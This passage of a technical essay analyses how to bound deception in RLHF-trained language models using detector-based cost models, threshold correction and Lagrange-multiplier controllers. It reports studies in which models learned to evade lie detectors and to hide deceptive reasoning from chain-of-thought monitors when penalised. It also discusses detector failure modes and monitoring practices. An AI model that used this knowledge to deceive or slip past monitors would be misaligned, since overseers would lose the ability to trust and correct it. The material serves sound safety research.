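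In Cundy and Gleave's experiment, the default KL coefficient was 0.1 and an undetected lie earned one point more than the truth. The split version of the two-answer example uses the same values, and its ideal model lies almost all the time. The honest models in the experiment seem to have stayed honest because training fell short of the ideal, which is a fragile kind of safety. Cundy and Gleave expect larger reward models to learn from fewer examples, which could require a higher TPR. But they found no clear trend with model size between 1 and 8 billion parameters, and models of every size were mostly honest when the TPR exceeded 90%.

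Their experiment had no Lagrange multiplier. A constraint could make evasion worse. As the model learns to avoid flags, the flagged rate falls and dual ascent lowers the multiplier λ, whereas a fixed penalty weight would stay the same.

The main experiment also assumed that a careful labeller would check every flagged answer, so a false alarm cost money but did not penalise an honest answer. Constrained training has no such check. In a preliminary variant without it, the results were similar for TPRs between 50% and 90%, but deception seemed to increase again at higher TPRs, where false alarms were more common. Cundy and Gleave suggest that penalised honest answers may give the model extra information about how the detector works. The evidence for this increase is weak because it rests partly on a single run, but it is a reason not to make a cost model flag as many answers as possible.

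The detector's published error rates show what is at stake in choosing how readily it flags answers:

| FPR | TPR | Threshold for a 2% budget | Flagged answers that are honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | About 68% | 1.5% | 7% |
| 1% | About 91% | 2.8% | 35% |
| 10% | About 99% | 11.8% | 83% |

*Approximate error rates from Cundy and Gleave. The last two columns are arithmetic for a model that deceives 2% of the time.*

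All three thresholds permit the same deception rate at the start of training. The strictest threshold rarely penalizes honest answers but leaves many lies unpenalized, so the model can learn from them, while the loosest mostly penalizes honest answers. The middle threshold looks best and is consistent with Cundy and Gleave's advice to use detectors with a TPR above 90%.

### How accurate cost models are

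In *Safe RLHF*, Dai and colleagues report that their cost models, which scored harm, correctly classified 95.6% of test answers in the first round, 84.5% in the second and 85.9% in the third. The drop came when they introduced prompts from deliberate attacks. The correction needs the TPR and FPR separately, and overall accuracy does not determine either. If a cost model for deception were 85% accurate on both honest and deceptive answers, a 2% budget would require a threshold of 16.4%, and about nine in ten flagged answers would be honest.

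Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, attribute some of these errors to the ranking term in the cost model's loss. When labellers compare two safe answers, this term raises the score of the less safe one. Pandit and colleagues argue that with enough comparisons, the score will rise above zero and the cost model will classify the answer as unsafe.

They give a counter-example with a very safe answer, whose score is fixed at −0.9, and another safe answer that is slightly worse, with score C. There are N comparisons in which the second answer is the worse one, and K labels that call it safe. The part of the loss that depends on C is:

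−N·log σ(C + 0.9) − K·log σ(−C)

The first term raises C and the second lowers it. They balance at C = 0.1, just on the unsafe side, when N is about twice K. Since K answers form K(K − 1)/2 pairs, Pandit and colleagues conclude that five answers to a prompt are enough to misclassify a safe one.

However, the counter-example does not match the loss that Dai and colleagues published, which includes a label term for both answers in every pair. An answer that appears in ten comparisons therefore gets ten label terms rather than five. N and K are then equal, and the balance moves to C = −0.45, which is on the safe side of zero. The ranking term still weakens the label's effect by stopping the score from falling further, but in this example it cannot push a safe answer's score above zero.

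Pandit and colleagues' test results are more troubling for *Safe RLHF* than their counter-example. They trained their own cost model on 2,500 answers labelled safe or unsafe, with no rankings. They then ran both cost models on a *Safe RLHF* model's answers to 1,000 prompts, and human experts checked the answers that each cost model had passed as safe:

| Cost model | Passed as safe | Confirmed safe | Actually unsafe |
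|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 94 | 86 | 8 |
| Pandit and colleagues | 786 | 714 | 72 |

*Results from Pandit and colleagues, for harmful content.*

At least 714 of the answers were safe, but the *Safe RLHF* cost model passed only 86 of them, an FPR of at least 88%. It seemed to react to alarming words. For example, it gave a high harm score to an answer that told a novelist to have a character call a locksmith. The other cost model missed at least a quarter of the unsafe answers, passing 72 of at most 286.

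These results do not show that ranking caused the false alarms. The two cost models also differed in their training data and underlying language model, and the test prompts came from Pandit and colleagues' own dataset. The *Safe RLHF* cost model also did badly on XSTest, an outside benchmark that mixes harmful prompts with harmless ones containing alarming words, so it probably is sensitive to such words. A cost model that penalised enthusiasm in sales pitches would make the same kind of mistake.

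The main support for the ranking term is that Dai and colleagues got a poorer result with an ordinary safety classifier. They explain that rankings give the model a direction to move in, while the labels are used to update the multiplier according to whether the model is within the limit. If only a yes-or-no verdict updates the multiplier, as suggested earlier, the threshold correction needs only that verdict's error rates. To test whether ranking improves the verdict, the designer could train the cost model with and without the ranking term on the same data and compare the true positive rates at the same false positive rate.

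### Lie detectors in 2026

Research on lie detection suggests that error rates may be higher for dishonesty than for harm, especially when a model has learned to lie through training. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four detectors at the UK's AI Security Institute. They fine-tuned 13 models to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender, and used the models' written reasoning to check that they held the hidden belief. For comparison, they instructed ordinary models to lie about trivia.

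They report balanced accuracy, the average of the TPR and the share of honest answers that a detector leaves unflagged. This converts directly into the quantity that the threshold correction divides by:

TPR − FPR = 2 × balanced accuracy − 1

For the three detectors that did not read the reasoning, median balanced accuracy was 0.81–0.85 when models lied on instruction and 0.50–0.65 when they had been trained to lie. TPR − FPR therefore fell from 0.62–0.70 to 0–0.30. At 0.30, an error of one percentage point in the flagged rate shifts the estimated deception rate by more than three points. At 0, the detector flags honest and deceptive answers equally often, so no threshold can limit deception.

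These models learned to lie by imitating examples, so the results may not carry over to models that learn to lie because lying earns reward. Cooney and colleagues also did not train any model to evade the detectors, which could reduce detection accuracy further. However, part of the decline came from badly placed cut-offs. One activation-based detector had a balanced accuracy of only 0.52 on the trained models, but its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random lie above a random honest answer, was 0.75. A better cut-off would recover some of the lost accuracy.

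A simple mistake can also make a cut-off wrong. An earlier study reported that such a detector had a TPR of at least 96% at an FPR of 1%. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in the study's calibration code, and correcting it lowered the TPR to 73.2%. In Cundy and Gleave's experiments, a TPR difference of about that size separated mostly honest models from mostly deceptive ones, though with a different detector and different data.

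A detector may also recognise only the kinds of lie in its training data. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, collected about 200,000 examples from open models in 12 settings, including denying an ability, agreeing with a user's mistake and giving false reasons for an answer. They trained detectors on half of the lie types and tested them on the rest. Training raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types it covered, but the AUROC on new types was only 0.70 to 0.75. Adding more varied training data did not help. A cost model trained on a sales assistant's lies about product features might therefore miss the assistant's first lies about refunds.

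Asking a larger model whether another AI had lied often worked better than using a fine-tuned detector. Qwen3-235B, an open model, reached an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 this way. A large model with a careful prompt may therefore be a better first cost model than a small trained one. However, it costs more to run on every answer, and nobody in this study trained a model against it.

Hopkins and colleagues also changed about 25% of their labels after a GPT-5 judge reviewed them with the full background information. The accuracy of the labels limits the reliability of any TPR or FPR calculated from them.

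Role-play makes labelling and detection harder because it can be unclear whether a model playing a character believes what it asserts. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) evaluates eight earlier detectors, including one trained on DolusChat, on models playing characters whose claims contradict the facts. It reports role-play failures and spurious correlations. A designer who excludes requested fiction from the budget should therefore include it when measuring the FPR, to check that the cost model does not flag it.

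### What the cost model should read

A cost model can read the language model's answers, written reasoning or internal activations. Reasoning is the most attractive input because the model may state there that it plans to mislead someone. In Cooney and colleagues' tests, a judge that read the reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the models trained to lie, far higher than the other detectors. This figure is somewhat inflated because they kept only cases in which the reasoning revealed the model's hidden belief.

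A penalty on deceptive reasoning may teach the model to stop writing it down. Cundy and Gleave describe earlier work by Baker and colleagues in which a model penalised in training for reasoning about cheating changed its reasoning to avoid the monitor. Ji and colleagues' run with an outside monitor, described earlier, fits this pattern. A designer who penalises reasoning could lose one of the best ways to check whether the budget is working.

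OpenAI considers it a mistake to let automated graders read a model's reasoning during reinforcement learning. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses OpenAI's disclosure that this happened in some training of recent models. The reviewer mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences.

Keeping reasoning away from graders may not be enough to keep it informative. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that reinforcement learning at the scale used at the time did not seem to make reasoning meaningfully harder to monitor. But TNW (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's when the model tried to evade oversight, though the cause is disputed.

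A similar concern arises if a detector reads the activations of the model in training, because the penalty may change how that model represents its lies. Cundy and Gleave avoided this by reading the activations of the original model, which training did not change. The trained model could then influence the detector only through the words it wrote, but the deceptive models still learned to evade it. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI uses activation classifiers as part of its monitoring and stops a flagged process if staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This does not involve rewarding the model when the classifiers find nothing.

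For a deception budget, it seems safest to give the cost model the prompt, the answer and the language model's replies to neutral questions, and to keep its reasoning and activations for checks that never affect the reward. The cost model will miss some lies that it could have caught by reading the reasoning, but the designer will have independent evidence to identify them. Repeatedly choosing training runs because they pass these checks would still somewhat favor models that evade them, so the designer should use the checks sparingly.

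### Keeping the threshold up to date

Training changes the cost model's error rates, so the designer has to measure them again as training continues. The designer can detect a change by labelling some of the answers that the cost model did not flag, but not by watching the flagged rate, because dual ascent holds that rate near the threshold.

Suppose the assistant writes 10,000 pitches and the cost model flags 670 of them, as it should at a threshold of 6.7%. People then label 1,000 of the unflagged pitches. If the TPR is still 0.9 and the FPR 0.05, they should find about 2 deceptive ones. If the TPR has fallen to 0.5 and the FPR is unchanged, they should find about 20. If the TPR has fallen to 0.5 and the FPR to 0.01, they should find about 62. These are expected counts calculated from the formula, but they differ enough that labelling even a modest sample would reveal serious drift.

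A routine for each stage of training could be:

1. Collect new answers from the current model on the prompts that the budget covers. Error rates measured on old answers or on another dataset may no longer apply.
2. Have people label random samples of the flagged and unflagged answers, using the model's replies to neutral questions. Scale each sample up to its full group to estimate the TPR, the FPR and the true deception rate.
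3. Look at the scores of unflagged answers too. In Cundy and Gleave's experiment, many undetected lies still scored well above honest answers, so a cluster just below the cut-off is a warning sign.
4. Retrain the cost model on the newly found lies and false alarms, and keep the older examples so that it does not forget earlier kinds of lie.
5. Measure its error rates again on labelled answers that were not part of the retraining, and recalculate the threshold.

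The last step matters even if the cost model has improved. Suppose the retrained cost model has a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.03. The threshold for a 2% budget is then 4.5%, and leaving it at 6.7% would permit 4.8% deception.

Retraining the cost model once per round, as in *Safe RLHF*, may be too slow if the model learns a lie that increases its reward soon after a check. The designer could instead repeat the routine whenever the model's KL divergence from the last checked version reaches a set value. If retraining no longer raises the TPR, or the FPR approaches the threshold, the designer should stop training and return to the last version whose deception rate people confirmed.

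## Keeping the multiplier from oscillating

Training may not settle at the threshold, even if the threshold is correct. The deception rate can swing above and below it for hundreds of updates, and the developer may release a checkpoint from any point in the swing. Researchers have tested most remedies on simulated robots or small classifiers, and a few on language models with limits on harmful content. None of the experiments below limited dishonesty.

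### Why the multiplier overshoots

Dual ascent adds up past violations, so λ depends on the whole history of training. Meanwhile, the model moves only part of the way towards the best behaviour for the current λ.

If the sales assistant deceives too often, λ rises. The pitches change gradually, so λ keeps rising past the value that would eventually produce a 2% deception rate. By the time the rate reaches 2%, λ is too high and the rate keeps falling. λ then falls, and may drop below the right value before the model has adjusted.

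Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, describe this behaviour with an equation that Platt and Barr derived in 1988. Let x stand for the model's parameters, f(x) for the quantity that training minimises, and v(x) for the amount by which the cost exceeds its limit. (The paper writes g for v, but g already stands for the extra reward from deception here.) If training ran continuously, the plain updates would be:

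ẋ = −∇f − λ∇v

λ̇ = α·v(x)

A dot means a rate of change, and ∇ gives the direction in which a quantity increases fastest. Differentiating the first line and substituting the second gives:

ẍ + Aẋ + α·v(x)·∇v = 0, where A = ∇²f + λ∇²v

This is the equation of a damped spring. The last term pulls the model back towards the limit, and the learning rate α sets the spring's stiffness. The middle term resists movement, and its strength depends on the curvature of the objective and the constraint. Platt and Barr showed that the oscillations die out if A is positive definite, meaning that the damping acts in every direction. Training a neural network doesn't guarantee this, although the KL term helps by adding curvature.

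### Oscillation in the two-answer example

In the two-answer example, a small rise in λ lowers the ideal deception rate by s times that rise, where s = ε(1 − ε)/β. Near a 2% deception rate, with ε = 0.02 and β = 0.1, s is 0.196. All figures for this example are again calculated, not measured.

Suppose that each update closes a fraction k of the gap between the model's deception rate and the ideal rate for the current λ. Let u be the deception rate minus 2%, and w be λ minus its correct value of 1.25. Then:

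u(new) = (1 − k)·u − k·s·w

w(new) = w + α·u

If every update multiplies both u and w by the same factor z, then z must satisfy:

z² − (2 − k)·z + (1 − k + αks) = 0

This equation has no real solution, and the pair therefore oscillates, when:

k < 4αε(1 − ε)/β

For α = 0.04, the value from the later rounds of *Safe RLHF*, the boundary is about 3% of the gap per update. A model that closes 5% per update approaches the budget smoothly. A model that closes 1% oscillates with a cycle of about 860 updates, but each swing is 12% as large as the one before. At 0.1%, a cycle takes about 2,300 updates and each swing is 57% as large as the one before. A run of a few hundred updates would end during the first cycle, so its log would look like a steady trend.

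The swings shrink as long as αs is below 1, and here it is 0.008. But a weaker KL term makes oscillation more likely. Reducing β to 0.01 raises the boundary from 0.03 to 0.31.

With no KL term, even a model that adjusts fully at every update never settles. When λ is just below 1, the model always deceives, and one update raises λ by 0.0392. The model then stops deceiving, and λ falls by 0.0008 per update, so it takes 49 updates to return to its starting value. The deception rate over each cycle of 50 updates averages exactly 2%, but one version of the model deceives in every answer and the other 49 never deceive.

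### Small budgets make overshoot slow to undo

The multiplier can rise much faster than it can fall, with or without a KL term. The deception rate can exceed a 2% budget by up to 98 percentage points but can fall below it by only 2. If nearly all answers are deceptive and α is 0.04, the plain additive update pushes λ 0.5 too high in about 13 updates. Undoing this takes at least 625 updates, even if the model stops deceiving completely. With a budget of 0.1%, it takes at least 12,500.

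*Safe RLHF*'s logarithmic update moves faster at these values of λ but has the same imbalance. It raises λ from 1.25 to 1.75 in 6 updates and takes about 290 to lower it to 1.25 again.

False alarms slow the multiplier's return further. At the corrected threshold of 6.7% from the earlier example, an entirely honest model's measured deception rate is only 1.7 points below the limit, so removing the same overshoot takes about 735 additive updates. Experiments on harm are of little help with this problem because harm scores can fall many points below their limit.

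An excessive multiplier directly lowers reward only slightly, since the example's ideal model already deceives very rarely. The side effects matter more, because each honest pitch that the cost model wrongly flags loses an extra 0.5 for hundreds of updates, which could push the assistant towards vague pitches.

A designer could reduce the imbalance by capping the excess that enters each multiplier update. With a cap of 10 percentage points, the multiplier would take 125 updates to overshoot by 0.5, instead of 13. But the penalty would also respond more slowly to a real burst of deception. This design suggestion needs testing.

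### Average guarantees and the released checkpoint

Developers normally release a single checkpoint, or saved version of the model, but theoretical guarantees often cover the average of many checkpoints instead. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* illustrates the difference with a problem that has no curvature, much like training without a KL term. If the model and the multiplier update simultaneously, each step multiplies their distance from the solution by √(1 + α²σ²), where α is the step size and σ measures how strongly each affects the other. At ασ = 0.1, the distance doubles in about 140 updates. The usual theory for such problems guarantees only that the average over updates approaches the solution, given suitable step sizes.

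*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) presents PD-DPO, a language-model method with this kind of guarantee. PD-DPO first trains a model on pairs of answers ranked for reward. It then repeatedly trains a second model on pairs ranked for cost, estimates that model's average cost from human safety judgements, and updates λ. After K rounds, it returns one of the K models chosen uniformly at random, so the bound on violations applies to the average across those models.

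Suppose the checkpoints alternate between deception rates of 0.1% and 3.9%. Their average meets a 2% budget, but a developer who releases one at random has an even chance of picking a model that deceives almost twice as often as the budget allows. Keeping every checkpoint and drawing one at random for each conversation would meet the budget on average, but it would be expensive, and half the conversations would still use the worse models. Releasing the checkpoint with the lowest measured rate is more practical, although that measurement will tend to be too low because the developer chose the best of several noisy results.

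Du and colleagues also cap λ at 2ρ. To find ρ, they take a model that is strictly within the limit and divide the reward it gives up by its margin below the limit. In the two-answer example, an always-honest model gives up about 0.027 and has a margin of 0.02, so ρ is about 1.35 and the cap is 2.7. The cap is above the required 1.25, but it still allows an overshoot that would take more than 1,800 updates to undo at α = 0.04. In practice, they tune ρ by experiment.

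Du and colleagues tested PD-DPO on Alpaca-7B with a limit on harm. One version kept λ fixed at a value from 1 to 4, so it could not oscillate. Another started from the model trained at λ = 2 and used an existing cost model to update λ. Less than an hour of this extra training improved the model substantially, although it still scored worse than the final *Safe RLHF* model on that project's test prompts. They also used questions from TruthfulQA, which is designed to test for common falsehoods, but scored the answers for helpfulness and harm, not truth.

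### Changing the step size

The simplest fix is to slow the multiplier down. If k is 0.01 in the two-answer example, reducing α below about 0.013 removes the oscillation. Updating the model several times before each multiplier update has a similar effect. Five model updates close about 4.9% of the gap, which is enough at α = 0.04.

Slower updates make the multiplier take longer to recover from an overshoot. At α = 0.0125, undoing an overshoot of 0.5 takes at least 2,000 updates. Stooke and colleagues note that convergence proofs have relied on a slowly updated multiplier, which can leave many versions of the model over the limit before the penalty takes full effect.

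The paper's own experiments used Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots try to reach goals without touching hazards. As the multiplier's learning rate increased, the swings in cost became shorter and smaller, and eventually disappeared. The higher learning rate kept the cost close to its limit, but the penalty fluctuated between extremes and the robots earned less reward.

In *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization*, Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues (2024) trained a support vector machine, a simple classifier whose correct multipliers are known. With standard update rules, small steps avoided divergence but did not reach the correct multipliers, while large steps increased the oscillations. Changing the step size alone may therefore not be enough.

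Momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, often helps train neural networks but can make a multiplier less stable. Sohrabi and colleagues show that it can raise λ more when the violation is shrinking than when it is growing. Averaging recent costs reduces noise but delays the multiplier's response. A cap on λ limits how far it can overshoot, but the cap must be above the value needed to meet the budget.

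Another remedy, called a dual restart, resets the multiplier to zero as soon as the model meets its limit. This prevents overshoot when the measurement is exact, but it is unsuitable for a small deception budget because sampling noise would trigger resets. If the true deception rate is 2%, about half the batches of 128 answers will have a measured rate below 2%. Each reset would remove the penalty entirely, and in the example, the ideal model without a penalty deceives in 99.98% of its answers.

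### Responding to the current violation

Engineers face the same problem with thermostats and other control systems. A standard solution is a PID controller, named after its proportional, integral and derivative terms. Stooke and colleagues use one to set the multiplier:

λ = max(0, K_P·(current excess) + K_I·(sum of past excesses) + K_D·(latest increase in cost))

Each of the three constants, called gains, sets the strength of one term. Plain dual ascent uses only the integral term, which maintains the penalty still needed after the model meets its limit. The proportional term responds immediately to a violation and falls to zero when the violation ends. The derivative term raises the penalty when the cost is increasing, even within the limit.

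In the spring equation, the proportional term increases the damping. For the two-answer example, oscillation now begins when:

k < 4αs/(1 + K_P·s)²

A proportional gain of 5 lowers the boundary from about 0.031 to 0.008, so a model that closes 1% of the gap per update no longer oscillates. But it makes λ sensitive to noise. At a true deception rate of 2%, the measured rate in batches of 128 answers has a standard deviation of about 1.2 percentage points. An error of that size moves λ by 0.06 through the proportional term, 125 times its immediate effect through the integral term at α = 0.04.

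In Safety Gym, adding the proportional term removed most of the oscillation while keeping rewards high over a wide range of learning rates. The derivative term also prevented the initial overshoot in a difficult task with a four-legged robot. These tests measured violations throughout training, which matters if a robot can damage something while it learns. A language model that practises on simulated customers deceives no real ones during training, so a designer should care more about how steady the later checkpoints are.

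Stooke and colleagues also address changes in reward scale, a problem that would affect language models. If a new reward model produces scores ten times larger, the correct λ also becomes ten times larger, and the old gains no longer suit it. They scale the cost part of each model update by the ratio of the reward gradient's size to the cost gradient's size. This made training almost identical when they multiplied the rewards by 0.1, 1 or 10. A designer who uses this method must multiply λ by that ratio before reading it as the penalty for a deceptive answer.

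Sohrabi and colleagues reduce the noise with a controller called νPI. It has no derivative term, and its proportional term uses a moving average of the excess:

average(new) = ν·average(old) + (1 − ν)·(current excess)

This is an ordinary proportional-integral controller when ν = 0. Raising ν to 0.99 reduces the noise in the example's proportional term from 0.06 to about 0.004, but it also slows the controller's response.

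νPI raises λ faster than dual ascent does when the violation is worse than its recent average, and more slowly when the violation is improving. If the improvement is large enough, νPI starts lowering λ before the model reaches the limit, which helps prevent overshoot.

In the support vector machine test, νPI was the only method that reached the correct multipliers. In a fairness task, a version of νPI without averaging amplified noise and made training unstable. νPI with ν = 0.99 reached 92.4% accuracy, compared with 89% for dual ascent, and both ended with a largest constraint violation of about 1.7%.

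A test on image classifiers may be the most useful comparison for a deception budget. The constraint allowed each layer to keep at most 30% of its connections. Dual ascent removed too many, leaving layers 5.2 to 27.8 percentage points below the limit, with a test accuracy of 84.1%. With νPI, layers ended between 1.7 points below the limit and 0.1 points above it, and accuracy was 86.2%, though raising the proportional gain too much left the classifiers slightly over the limit. A first-round *Safe RLHF* model also ended far inside its harm limit with a low reward, which could have the same cause as dual ascent's excess pruning.

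### Tightening the threshold gradually

PID gains that work for one task may work badly for another. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid this with active disturbance rejection control (ADRC). The controller treats noise and changes in the model's behaviour as one unknown disturbance. It estimates this disturbance from recent costs and compensates for it when setting λ. A rule based on the observed costs sets how quickly the estimate responds.

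The controller also replaces the threshold with a temporary target, which starts at the current cost and moves smoothly to the real threshold. For an assistant that begins at a steady 20% deception rate and has a 2% threshold, the target after t updates could be:

2% + 18%·(1 + 0.1t)·exp(−0.1t)

The target is then about 15% after 10 updates, 5.6% after 30 and 2.7% after 50. The multiplier adds up deviations from this moving target, so it accumulates a much smaller excess at the start. This addresses the imbalance that comes with small budgets.

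Once the threshold stops moving, the final formula for λ has the same three terms as PID, and the method differs only in how it chooses the gains. Anyone who implements the method from the paper's derivation will find that the printed model adds λ to the acceleration of the cost, although a larger penalty should reduce that acceleration. Reversing the sign in both the model and the disturbance estimate gives the final formula.

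The researchers tested ADRC on simulated robots and vehicles. In one racing task, they also removed parts of the method:

| Multiplier update | Share of training in violation | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Dual ascent | 84.4% | 53.4 |
| PID | 79.3% | 46.4 |
| ADRC without the moving target | 65.4% | 36.4 |
| ADRC without the observer gain | 54.1% | 34.7 |
| Full ADRC | 33.1% | 21.2 |

*Results from a simulated racing task. Lower figures are better.*

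The moving target contributed a lot, and a designer could add it to any multiplier update without the rest of the controller. But the improvement varied widely. In the main comparison of four learning algorithms on two tasks, training with ADRC still violated the constraint 29% to 71% of the time. With one algorithm on the racing task, ADRC lowered the rate only to 68.4%, from 71.4% under dual ascent. Zhang and colleagues don't test language models.

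### Optimistic updates

An optimistic update assumes that the latest change will continue. For the multiplier, it replaces the current excess e(t) with:

2e(t) − e(t − 1) = e(t) + [e(t) − e(t − 1)]

The part in square brackets is the change since the last update. These changes add up over training to a proportional term, so an optimistic multiplier is a proportional-integral controller with two equal gains, as Sohrabi and colleagues point out. At α = 0.04, the proportional gain is also 0.04, which moves the boundary for oscillation in the two-answer example only from 0.0314 to 0.0309.

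The full method in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* also predicts the next model. Its guarantee covers the last model instead of an average. If each model update is exact, a bound on the distance to the optimum shrinks by a constant factor each round. With a neural network and sampled answers, the last model only comes close to the optimum, and how close depends on the estimation error. Like Chittepu and colleagues' proof, this one does not cover a deception budget of zero.

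The paper includes its own two-answer example, with the limit and starting rate both at 30%, β = 0.05 and a multiplier step of 0.6. Plain updates oscillate and diverge, while optimistic ones converge. The linear analysis above predicts that divergence if the model and multiplier update together, because αε(1 − ε)/β is 2.5. Plain updates should converge with a multiplier step below about 0.24. The example therefore shows that optimistic updates can converge with large steps, but doesn't establish that they help with ordinary ones.

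The same caution applies to its language-model experiment, which trained Alpaca-7B with the reward and harm-cost models from *Safe RLHF*. The learning rates were deliberately aggressive, including 0.5 for the multiplier. The model received standard PPO updates, and only the logarithm of λ received the optimistic correction. Optimistic training met the harm limit with a competitive reward, while plain training ended less safe. This is evidence that a simple proportional correction can help when training a language model, but a comparison with a well-tuned plain multiplier would be more informative.

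### Finding the multiplier before training

If the designer knew the right multiplier, training would not need to search for it. In the two-answer example, one measurement from a fully adjusted model is enough:

correct λ = current λ + β·(logit p − logit ε)

At λ = 1, the deception rate is 20%, and the formula gives λ = 1.25 for a 2% budget. The reward for deception varies across real prompts, so this would be only a first estimate.

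Chittepu and colleagues calculate the multiplier from a model that never changes, which removes the feedback loop. Their method, Lagrangian Reward Augmentation (LARA), works as follows:

1. Sample several answers to each of a small set of prompts, and score their reward and cost.
2. For a trial value of λ, weight each answer by exp((r − λc)/β) and calculate the weighted average cost.
3. Raise λ if the average is above the threshold and lower it if the average is below. Since a higher λ can never raise the ideal model's expected cost, a binary search finds the answer quickly.
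4. For each new prompt, sample N answers from the frozen model and return the one with the highest r − λc. This is called best-of-N sampling.

The harm tests of LARA used Llama and Qwen models with 3 billion parameters. Values of λ below the calculated one broke the limit, while higher values reduced helpfulness unnecessarily. Best-of-N with LARA had the best balance of helpfulness and harm among the methods that left the model frozen, but *Safe RLHF* did better. A GPT-4o-mini judge gave similar scores across values of λ. Its helpfulness and harmlessness scores were strongly correlated, so it may have been judging overall quality.

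The paper's claim that the calculated λ is exact for best-of-N seems too strong. The calculation assumes the ideal model from the KL formula, and best-of-N produces a different distribution. In the two-answer example with N = 4, best-of-N returns a deceptive answer 59% of the time when λ is below 1 and 0.16% of the time when λ is above 1, so no λ on either side of 1 gives 2%. A designer should therefore measure the deception rate of the best-of-N answers directly.

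Using LARA to choose a multiplier for later training has a different risk, because the frozen model may rarely tell the lies that training would reinforce. Suppose the starting model deceives once in 1,000 answers and the other inputs stay the same. Training without a penalty would raise the rate to about 96%, and meeting a 2% budget would require λ ≈ 0.70. But with 20 samples per prompt, only about 2% of prompts would have any deceptive samples. LARA would estimate that the rate without a penalty is just under 2%, which is within budget, and set λ to about zero. Adding lies found in earlier training runs to the samples could help, if the designer corrects their weights.

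### Choosing a remedy and reading the log

The evidence from language models is thin, and all of it concerns harm:

| Remedy | Where researchers tested it |
|---|---|
| PID control | Simulated robots |
| νPI | A support vector machine, a fairness task and image classifiers |
| ADRC | Simulated robots and vehicles |
| Optimistic updates | A language model with 7 billion parameters |
| Primal-dual DPO | A language model with 7 billion parameters |
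| LARA | Frozen language models, mostly with 3 billion parameters |

*The tests in the experiments described above.*

A cautious designer could start with several model updates per multiplier update and lower the threshold gradually. If the rate still oscillates, a small proportional term based on an averaged excess is a cheap next step. The training log can help to identify what has gone wrong:

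| Pattern in the log | Likely fault | First thing to try |
|---|---|---|
| Cost and multiplier move in waves, and the multiplier peaks a quarter of a cycle after the cost | The model adjusts too slowly for the multiplier's step size | More model updates per multiplier update, or a proportional term |
| Cost stays near its minimum while the multiplier falls in an almost straight line | Overshoot with a small budget | Reset the multiplier to an estimated value and cap the excess in each update |
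| Cost stays above the threshold while the multiplier rises very slowly | The step size is too small | A larger step size or a higher initial multiplier |
| The multiplier jumps between extremes and reward stops improving | The step size is too large | A smaller step size |
| The multiplier jumps with the cost in each batch, without a delay | The proportional term is amplifying noise | Larger batches or more averaging |
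| The multiplier stays at its cap while cost remains above the threshold | The cap is too low, or the model cannot meet the limit | Check the cost model's false positive rate before raising the cap |
| Average cost is steady, but individual batches vary more than chance would explain | The averaging hides an oscillation | Test several recent checkpoints separately |

The last pattern is easy to miss in a log that records only a moving average. With batches of 128 answers and a constant 2% deception rate, the measured rate has a standard deviation of about 1.2 percentage points across batches. If checkpoints alternate between 0.1% and 3.9%, the standard deviation is about 2.3 points. A few dozen batches should be enough to distinguish the two cases.

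## Choosing between a constraint and a fixed penalty weight

A fixed penalty weight cannot oscillate, but unlike a multiplier, it is not adjusted automatically if it is wrong. Which approach bounds deception more reliably therefore depends on how well the designer knows the reward for deceiving and the cost model's error rates, and on whether either changes during training.

No published comparison of the two approaches seems to measure dishonesty. The language-model experiments below measured harmful content, and the others measured neither harm nor dishonesty. All figures in the two-answer example are calculated rather than taken from an experiment.

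### When both give the same model

In the two-answer example, a fixed weight of 1.25 and a 2% budget lead to the same model if the reward for deception, g, is known and stays at 1. Under the constraint, the weight reaches 1.25 during training, while a designer who uses a fixed weight has to work out that value beforehand.

In general, some penalty weight makes the best model within the budget also the best model for the penalised objective exactly when the duality gap is zero. The gap is the lowest D(λ) minus V(ε), where V(ε) is the best value of E[r] − β·KL that a model can reach within the budget and D(λ) is the best value of the Lagrangian at a given λ. D(λ) is never below V(ε), because the term −λ(E[c] − ε) does not lower the Lagrangian for a model within the budget. In the example, D(1.25) and V(0.02) are both about 0.0047, so the gap is zero.

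The averages E[r] and E[c] are linear in the probabilities of the answers, and the KL term makes the objective strictly concave, so a blend of two different models always scores better than the average of their scores. Because the problem is also strictly feasible, some fixed penalty weight gives the same best model as the constraint. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) proves a similar result for a limit on how far a model's mix of perspectives may depart from a target mix. For every such limit that is binding and above zero, some penalty gives the same unique best model as the constraint. Requiring an exact match to the target generally takes an infinite penalty, much as a deception budget of zero does.

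The proof also works in the other direction, since any positive penalty weight gives the best model for a limit set at the deception rate that model reaches. With a fixed weight, the designer therefore gets the best model for a deception rate they did not choose.

The equivalence is weaker in practice because it concerns ideal probabilities over answers, which a neural network may not be able to represent or learn. It also depends on the KL term, since no weight reliably produces a 2% deception rate without it. A very small KL coefficient makes the rate almost as hard to control. With β = 0.01, the weight that gives a 2% rate is about 1.03, but a weight 10% lower gives 99.8% deception and one 10% higher gives almost none.

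### How each responds to a change

Even at β = 0.1, a modest mistake in the weight matters. Setting it 10% too low gives a deception rate of 6.7%, and setting it 10% too high gives 0.6%. With a budget, setting it 10% too low gives 1.8%, and 10% too high gives 2.2%.

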